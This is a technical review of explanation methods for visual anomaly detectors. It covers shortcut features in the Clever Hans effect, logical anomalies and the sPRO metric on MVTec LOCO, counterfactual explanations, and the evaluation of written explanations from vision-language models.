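Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used an explanation to predict a detector's failure and then caused that failure. (The figures here are from the preprint; a journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.) Their main detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared pixel distances to the training images. This simple method reached F1 scores of about 0.9 or more on five MVTec AD categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood).

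An ordinary heatmap of D2Neighbors mostly marked the defects, but it also gave a noticeable share of the score to the background. To find out what the detector was responding to there, the researchers divided the score among spatial frequencies as well as pixels. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform expresses any image as a sum of fixed wave patterns $v_k$, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the image and training image $j$. The transform leaves its length unchanged:

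$$\|\delta_j\|^2 = \sum_k (v_k^T \delta_j)^2$$

Relevance propagation gives each training image a share $R_j$ of the score, and frequency $k$ then receives

$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{(v_k^T \delta_j)^2}{\|\delta_j\|^2}\,R_j$$

For an image of two pixels, the low-frequency pattern is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the high-frequency pattern is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. If the difference is (3,1), the pixels contribute 9 and 1, while the low and high frequencies contribute 8 and 2. Both pairs add up to exactly 10, and the detector is the same in both cases.

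The defects showed up mostly in the middle frequencies. Much of the unexplained background came from the high frequencies, which also showed the text on the capsules, specks on the pills and single hairs of the toothbrushes. These details are usually harmless. If the score depended on them, removing high frequencies from new images should lower it, and the detector should miss defective parts.

The researchers had shrunk the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and drops the rest. For an image 1,024 pixels wide, it keeps only about one pixel in 21, so fine texture turns into pixel noise. They then resized the test images with antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels first. A factory could easily make this change by accident. The pictures became smoother and, to a human eye, better, but the average F1 score of D2Neighbors fell from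 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective images it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

They repeated this with other versions of the distance. D2Neighbors normally sums squared differences, which is $p=2$ in $\sum_i |\delta_i|^p$. Suppose a defect makes one pixel differ by 1, and noise makes 100 pixels differ by 0.1. The noise contributes ten times as much as the defect with $p=1$, the same with $p=2$, and a hundredth as much with $p=4$. The version with $p=1$ should therefore suffer most from a change in the noise. The table gives F1 scores before and after the switch:

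| Detector | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, $p=1$ | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, $p=2$ | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, $p=4$ | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
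| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.85 |

The averages follow the expected order, and the results for capsules, which lie on a rough surface, follow it closely. The results for bottles and toothbrushes do not, because the version with $p=4$ lost the most on them.

The fix was to apply an 11 × 11 pixel Gaussian blur to all input images, both training and new. After the switch, D2Neighbors with the blur scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96. Even on the original images, the blur raised PatchCore from 0.92 to 0.97.

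This is the strongest evidence of the effect in anomaly detection, because the researchers changed the feature that the explanation had identified and the score changed as predicted. An unfaithful explanation would probably have failed this test. The test did not use the defect masks, so neither an incomplete mask nor an awkward subtraction could have produced the result.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage is to the detector's ability to tell sound parts from defective ones. Fine noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in both the new image and the stored one adds about $2\sigma^2$ per pixel to their squared distance, and smoothing the new image removes about half of this. Suppose noise adds 200 to every score, a defect adds 30, and the threshold is 215. After smoothing, sound parts score 100 and defective ones 130. The detector now misses every defect, but a lower threshold would fix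 this because defective parts still score higher than sound ones. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the missed defects to a general fall in the scores, which fits this account. But the blur also improved some results on the original images, so the noise probably harmed the ranking somewhat too.

The evidence for PatchCore is less direct, because the frequency analysis covered only D2Neighbors. The researchers suggest that antialiasing weakened the thin bent hairs that mark a defective toothbrush until the network's features no longer captured them. But the blur weakens these hairs even more, and PatchCore with the blur still scored 0.98 on toothbrushes after the switch. A simpler cause may be a mismatch between the stored patches and the new images, which the blur would also remove because it makes the two versions of each photograph nearly identical.

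Feature-based detectors are sensitive to how images and features are processed. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared settings for normalising images, preserving their shape, pooling features and enlarging feature maps. The average detection score was 96.34 with one combination of settings and 91.22 with the opposite combination.

### Shortcuts in pretrained features

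Detectors that use features from a pretrained network can inherit its reliance on irrelevant features. Kauffmann and colleagues examined several such networks with a version of relevance propagation that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions. In PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, the similarity between chest X-rays of two COVID patients came largely from the text printed on both. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's features had an accuracy of 88.6%, but only 75.2% on the images from more varied sources, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID.

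The original CLIP rated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner of the photographs. Adding such a logo to pictures of every kind of truck lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. After the researchers removed the five feature channels that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. Removing 20 channels lowered accuracy by about four points on both sets, so the fix works only when few channels are removed. These were classifiers, but memory-bank detectors also compare features, and one built on CLIP could respond to a new label on a machine part in the same way.

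*SPARC* (2026) notes that memory-bank and CLIP detectors assume that features in use will match those in training, and that real deployments routinely break this assumption. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, measured the effect by changing the background of the MVTec AD test images, for example the colour behind a hazelnut, without changing the products. Reverse distillation's image AUROC fell from 98.5% to 56.8%, and that of GLAD, a newer detector, fell from 99.3% to 63.7%. They also trained detectors on brain scans that included the skull and tested them on scans without it. Reverse distillation fell from 98.6% to 43.7%, which is below chance.

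Mirzaei and colleagues show that the scores depend heavily on the background, and conclude that detectors use style as a shortcut. But sound and broken hazelnuts had the same background in the original test, so the background cannot have produced the 98.5%. These detectors were probably right about the hazelnuts for a good reason, and changing the background then obscured the signal. The date-stamp detector is different because the irrelevant feature did separate the sound parts from the scratched ones.

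Their remedy uses Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary pretrained network to find the regions that matter most to the object. The training program distorts these regions to make artificial anomalies and leaves the background intact. The resulting detector reached 94.2% on the original MVTec AD images and 87.6% on the altered ones. Distorting random regions instead gave 92.9% and 78.0%. The comparison shows that the heatmaps identified useful regions, whether or not they correctly explain the pretrained network.

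PatchCore has the same weakness when photography conditions change. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), its average image AUROC on the RobustAD dataset fell from 0.87 to 0.61 after such a change, and its AUROC on one category fell to 0.39. Adding more normal images to the bank raised the average only to 0.613. The paper breaks PatchCore's features into simpler ones, labels each as a distractor or a sign of an anomaly, and suppresses or amplifies it accordingly. A control does the same with equally many randomly chosen features, to check whether any gain comes from the labels or just from changing the strength of some features.

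Detectors that compare images with text can be right for reasons other than the ones people assume. Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, studied detectors that score a patch against two fixed vectors, one for a description of normal tissue and one for abnormal tissue. Unlike WinCLIP, they also train a small network, the adapter, that turns image features into a patch vector $u$ of length one. With $a_N$ and $a_A$ for the two text vectors and $\tau$ for a constant, the probability of an anomaly depends only on

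$$\tau\, u \cdot (a_A - a_N)$$

If both text vectors are rotated together, the adapter can learn to rotate its output in the same way, which leaves the product unchanged. The direction of the text vectors, which carries the meaning of the words, therefore makes no difference to what the trained detector can compute. Only the length of their difference multiplied by $\tau$ still matters. This equals $\tau\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Descriptions of normal and abnormal tissue are very alike, with a typical $\rho$ of 0.986, so the square root is 0.17. For two unrelated vectors it is 1.41, more than eight times as large.

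The experimental results matched the proof. Across seven medical datasets, image AUROCs with random vectors of the right $\rho$ differed from those with the correct descriptions by only about 0.2 points on average. A brain tumour detector did equally well (92.9%) with descriptions of liver scans. In MVFA, a published detector that the proof does not strictly cover, replacing the correct descriptions with unrelated vectors lowered the result from 94.8% to 73.7%, but restoring the scale, without any text, brought it back to 94.5%.

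A heatmap from such a detector may mark a tumour accurately, but its caption, "similarity to abnormal tissue", would be misleading, because the detector works as well without the words. This does not apply to WinCLIP, which has no trained adapter to compensate for a change in the text. For a trained detector, an engineer can check by replacing the text with random vectors of the same $\rho$ and retraining the adapter. If the accuracy and the maps barely change, the descriptions do not explain what the detector found.

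## Anomalies that no region can show

The factory's engineers could paste a March stamp over a June one because a stamp has a specific location in the picture, but some faults have no location. If a bag of hardware should hold two screws but holds one, every part in it may be flawless, and the missing screw could have been anywhere in the bag. In *PUAD*, Sugawara and Imamura (2024) call such faults unpicturable and argue that even a person could not decide where on a heatmap to draw the missing screw.

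### Which pixels should turn red

A missing part has an exact location only if the part has a fixed position. When a transistor is absent from a circuit board, a correct map marks the bare spot where it belongs. In a box of pushpins with one pin per compartment, a correct map marks the empty compartment. The pin could lie anywhere in that compartment, so no pin-sized patch within it is a better answer than another. For the bag of screws, the only defensible region is the whole bag.

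An extra item is visible but no easier to mark. Suppose one cable should join two connectors and a photograph shows two cables. Either could be the extra one. Suppose also that a detector's score is the absolute difference between the number of cables and one, so the score is 1 for two cables, 0 for one and 1 for none. If the baseline is an empty background, adding the first cable lowers the score from 1 to 0, and adding the second raises it back to 1. Each cable's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, so the map is blank. Removing both cables at once doesn't reveal them either, because the score stays at 1.

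Two parts can also be normal separately and wrong together, like orange juice in a bottle with a cherry on the label. Changing either the juice or the label would fix the bottle, but a heatmap that marks both looks like a map of two defects.

When an object is the wrong colour, every pixel of it is anomalous, so a correct map marks the whole object. A map of an object with the wrong shape or material could look the same. If a mill weaves an entire carpet from the wrong yarn, a correct map is red everywhere and shows only that the carpet is anomalous. A display program that subtracts each map's smallest value before colouring it would make this map blank.

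### How MVTec LOCO marks a missing part

MVTec LOCO (short for "logical constraints"), a 2022 dataset, collects faults of this kind. Its creators call them logical anomalies, as opposed to structural ones such as scratches and dents. According to *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), it is still the standard benchmark for them. It has 3,644 photographs of five products, each with its own rules. For example, a normal screw bag contains two washers, two nuts, a long screw and a short one. *LogicQA* (2025) reports 561 test images with logical anomalies and 575 normal ones. The other 432 test images show structural damage.

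The annotators marked every area that could be the cause of the anomaly. They marked the whole of an empty pushpin compartment, both cables when one was surplus, the juice and the picture on the label of the mislabelled bottle, and the entire bag when a screw was missing from it.

Ordinary per-region overlap (PRO) would penalise a map for marking only a pin-sized patch of the compartment. MVTec LOCO therefore uses a saturated version, sPRO. Let $M$ be the set of marked pixels and $C_1,\dots,C_K$ the annotated regions. Each region gets a saturation threshold $s_k$, the area that a map has to mark for full credit:

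$$\mathrm{sPRO} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\left(\frac{|M\cap C_k|}{s_k},\ 1\right)$$

For a missing part, $s_k$ is the area of the part, for a surplus cable it is the area of one cable, and for the bottle it is the area of the cherry. For a scratch it is the area of the whole mask, which gives the ordinary PRO. If a compartment covers 10,000 pixels and a pin 1,000, a map that marks any 1,000 pixels of the compartment gets 100%, where PRO would give 10%. False alarms are measured separately, as the share of pixels outside all annotated regions that the map marks. The benchmark averages sPRO over the thresholds at which this share is at most 5%.

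This sensibly avoids penalizing correct answers, but a large mask also accepts many wrong ones. Suppose a bag has 20 times the area of its missing screw. A random-noise map that marks 5% of the pixels outside the bag also marks about 5% of the bag, an area as large as the screw, so its sPRO is 100%. Averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 5%, random noise scores 50% on this defect, compared with 2.5% under PRO. A map that is red on an intact washer could also get full credit, since the washer lies in the bag.

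### Finding faults without locating them

Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, compared detectors on the whole dataset, including the structural defects. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Detector | Image AUROC | sPRO |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.6 | 34.4 |
| UniNet | 83.0 | 65.5 |
| Dinomaly | 83.4 | 64.8 |
| SALAD | 93.2 | 63.3 |
| CSAD | 92.9 | 70.6 |
| LogiCo | 96.3 | 72.9 |

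PatchCore is highly accurate on MVTec AD but does poorly on these anomalies, because every patch of a bag with a missing nut looks normal. SALAD and CSAD also model which components the image contains. SALAD is ten points better than UniNet at deciding whether a product is faulty, but slightly worse at locating the fault. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the global branch that most such detectors have, which judges the image as a whole. This branch usually produces no map, so a detector can flag an image as faulty while its heatmap highlights nothing.

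Sugawara and Imamura deliberately added such a branch to EfficientAD, which takes its score from its anomaly map and failed on bags with missing screws and breakfast boxes with an extra orange. Their branch averages each learned feature over all positions in the image and measures the Mahalanobis distance of these averages from those of normal images. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC on screw bags from 69.4% to 81.1%, and the average over all five products from 89.0% to 93.1%.

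The new branch cannot say where the fault is, and no attribution method applied to those features can recover it. If $y_{hw}$ is the feature vector at row $h$ and column $w$ of an $H \times W$ grid, $\bar y$ the average over the grid and $D$ the distance, then

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial y_{hw}} = \frac{1}{HW}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial \bar y}$$

which is the same for every cell. Grad-CAM would multiply this gradient by the channels' values, with an odd result. If fewer screws mean a higher score, a channel that responds to screws gets a negative weight. The map of what lowers the score would then mark the screws that are still in the bag.

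LogiCo uses the highest value in its anomaly map as the image's score. It first sorts the patches into named components. One of its networks then learns to find faults in the resulting component map from artificial examples in which a program has deleted, replaced or duplicated a component. This network receives only the component map, where a duplicated component and its copy may look alike. Unless their positions show which is the copy, the network has no basis for marking one rather than the other.

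### The green seven

An altered image can show what would make an anomaly normal, without the need to choose a region to highlight. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with coloured handwritten digits. The normal images were red digits of any kind and the digit one in any colour. A green seven is anomalous, but it would be normal if it were either red or a one.

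They first looked at heatmaps from FCDD, the detector whose score is the sum of its map. The maps marked the horizontal bar of a seven, the circle of a nine and the whole of an eight, which are the strokes that a one doesn't have. The maps didn't show that a change of colour would have been enough.

FCDD is itself a detector, separate from the three they went on to explain, so the comparison also mixes two detectors. But any heatmap would have difficulty explaining the seven. The colour is in every stroke, including the bar, and a heatmap with one number per pixel cannot distinguish a stroke that should not be there from one that should be red.

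Their alternative is a counterfactual, an altered copy of the anomaly that the detector scores as normal and that differs from the original as little as possible. A generator network $G(x,\alpha,k)$ produces it from the image $x$, a target anomaly score $\alpha$ and a number $k$ that selects one of several kinds of change. The detector $\phi$ stays fixed while the generator learns to meet five demands:

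- The altered copy should get the target score, so $\phi(G(x,\alpha,k)) \approx \alpha$.
- The copy should look real enough to fool a discriminator, as in a GAN.
- If the target is the score that the image already has, the generator should return the image unchanged, which keeps $\|x - G(x,\phi(x),k)\|_1$ small.
- Given the altered copy and the original score, the generator should recover the original image. This discourages changes that it could not undo.
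- A separate classifier compares the image with its copy and has to identify $k$, so different values of $k$ have to produce recognisably different changes.

After training, the generator receives an anomaly with the target score 0 and each value of $k$ in turn. With two values, it turned the coloured digits into 1s of the same colour for the first and into red digits of the same shape for the second. Together, the two images show that a digit would be normal if it were either a 1 or red, which a heatmap cannot express.

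### Does the detector accept the altered images?

Liznerski and colleagues tested three detectors. BCE is an ordinary classifier that learns to tell normal images from unrelated ones. HSC also trains on unrelated images, but it learns a sphere that encloses the features of the normal ones. DSVDD learns such a sphere without unrelated images.

If a counterfactual works, the detector should no longer be able to tell it from a normal image, so the AUROC should fall to about 50%. The table compares the AUROC for the untouched anomalies, which Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of *Reimagining Anomalies*, with the AUROC for their counterfactuals:

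| Images | BCE | HSC | DSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 97.1 → 55.6 | 95.7 → 55.8 | 76.9 → 61.5 |
| Grey digits, one normal | 97.7 → 72.0 | 97.6 → 80.8 | 78.8 → 75.2 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), one class normal | 96.0 → 47.5 | 95.9 → 49.9 | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| Traffic signs | 94.3 → 50.2 | 93.0 → 48.6 | 58.2 → 53.1 |

The method works well for BCE and HSC on three of the four sets. On grey digits, the detector still scores many counterfactuals as anomalous. Liznerski and colleagues suspect that requiring two distinct changes is too strict when normal images vary so little. DSVDD's 54.6 on photographs is almost no evidence of success, because the detector barely separated the untouched anomalies from normal images. The 2024 version acknowledges that counterfactuals for DSVDD sometimes reproduce the anomaly.

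A detector can accept an image that doesn't look normal to a person. Liznerski and colleagues measured realism by how far the counterfactuals are from normal images in the features of a standard network, on a scale where the untouched anomalies are at 100%. BCE's counterfactuals for the coloured digits were at 56%. HSC's counterfactuals for the photographs were at 300%, although HSC scored them as normal. With ships as the normal class, HSC's counterfactuals often kept something like the original object and changed the background, which suggests that the detector relies on water more than on ships. An unrealistic counterfactual can therefore show an engineer what the detector will accept.

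In another experiment, a classifier learned to separate the normal digits from blue anomalies only. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for BCE with unrelated images. The generator made passable normal versions of a blue zero but not of a yellow eight. Liznerski and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier was biased towards blue. The AUROC supports their interpretation, but the pictures alone could also mean that the generator had trouble learning.

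### How much of the answer comes from the generator

A counterfactual shows one change that the detector accepts, and the generator's training influences which one. Liznerski and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a generator trained only for realism reproduces the distribution of its training images. Training it to achieve low anomaly scores as well moves it away from that distribution. Each counterfactual is a compromise between realism, a low anomaly score and small changes to the image.

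In the date-stamp factory, the old detector relies on the stamp, so the smallest change that stops the alarm on a scratched June part is to give it a March stamp and leave the scratch in place. That picture would expose the detector's fault at once. But the discriminator was trained only on undamaged parts, so training also pushes the generator to remove the scratch. If the generator changes both, the engineers see an undamaged March part and can't tell which change stopped the alarm. Similarly, one counterfactual for HSC changed both the colour and the shape of a digit, although changing either would have been enough.

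The number of changes is also fixed in advance. Liznerski and colleagues used two, so if the detector had three ways to judge an image normal, the method would show only two of them. If there is only one way, the generator has to find some other difference. With grey sevens as the normal class, it drew sevens with and without a horizontal bar. This shows that the detector accepts both, but the bar is not a reason for the alarm.

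For larger photographs, they first edit the image with a diffusion model and a text prompt that names the normal class. If zebras are normal, the word "zebra" in the prompt adds zebras to the picture, whether or not the detector uses stripes. The detector influences the result only in the later step, when the generator adjusts it.

Engineers can check a counterfactual without the generator. For example, they can recolour a green seven in an ordinary image editor, change nothing else and compute the new score. They then use the counterfactual only to choose which edit to try, and rely on the detector's response to that edit as evidence.

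Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual doesn't divide up the score, so an engineer cannot tell how much each fault contributed. A small repair may also be hard to spot without comparing the two images. A heatmap is simpler for a defect such as a scratch. On MVTec AD the counterfactual method produced convincing repaired products, but Liznerski and colleagues concluded that they added little because the detectors' behaviour is less mysterious there.

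### Explanations in words

A sentence can express "one screw is missing" without choosing a place for the screw. The most reliable way to get such a sentence is to build the detector out of the checks that the sentence reports. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, identify the parts in a photograph, measure them and compare the results with explicit rules. For a measurement $m$ with a normal range from $L$ to $U$ and a scale $b$, the violation is

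$$r = \frac{\max(0,\ L-m,\ m-U)}{b}$$

In one image the ratio of a rope to its reference was 1.362, above the normal limit of 1.174. The program converts each violation into a score that depends on how rare it is among normal images, and the image's score is the largest of these scores plus 1% of their sum. It then picks a small set of violations that is enough to cause the alarm, and a language model turns them into sentences that cite the measurements. The detector reached an AUROC of 98.2% on the logical anomalies of MVTec LOCO.

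These sentences describe the calculation that produced the verdict. They don't explain how the networks arrived at the counts and measurements, which can be wrong. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* uses a ready-made segmentation network to count parts and reports its count explanations in a form such as "label: 0 vs. 2". That network found different numbers of nuts in two normal bags with identical parts. An explanation based on a miscount correctly describes how the score was calculated but gives false information about the bag. The method reached only 77.2% on logical anomalies in screw bags, compared with 99.3% for PSAD, which learns the parts from annotated images. SGDB also needs annotated parts, and someone has to write its rules.

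Vision-language models need no rules because they answer a question about a photograph in free text. To evaluate such answers with AnomalyJev, Wang and colleagues asked 11 models whether a product had a defect, what type it was and where, and collected 11,586 explanations. A small language model extracts the claims by choosing from fixed lists of verdicts, defect types and cells of a 3 × 3 grid. The resulting faithfulness score measures whether the claims are correct, not whether the verdict depended on them.

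They also score completeness. On a defective image, a correct verdict earns 0.5, and the correct defect type and location add 0.25 each. The bare answer "there is a defect" therefore gets 1 for faithfulness and 0.5 for completeness.

The five models specialised in anomaly detection averaged 0.503 for faithfulness and 0.543 for completeness, and the six general-purpose models averaged 0.439 and 0.514. Neither difference was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.37 and 0.42). Eleven models are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the specialised ones, but the top scores were split between the two groups. The general-purpose model LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest completeness. The specialised model AnomalyGPT had the highest faithfulness, largely because its stock phrases seldom contain a detail that could be wrong. It also often reported anomalies that were not there.

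Completeness was 0.36 to 0.49 on MVTec LOCO and 0.50 to 0.75 on MVTec AD, so the models described logical anomalies worse, even though words should suit these anomalies best. The scoring accounts for some of the gap. If a mask covers at least seven of the nine grid cells, an explanation gets no credit for stating a location, so a perfect description of a screw missing from a bag that fills the frame scores at most 0.75. The rules also ignore any count of anomalies that an explanation gives.

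Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation doesn't outline the fault. If a vision-language model writes the explanation, it can also give a correct reason that had no effect on its verdict. Engineers can test the reason by editing the photograph. If the stated reason is a second cable, they remove one cable from the image and ask the model again. A heatmap that was red on both cables would have led them to remove both, which would leave the product faulty.
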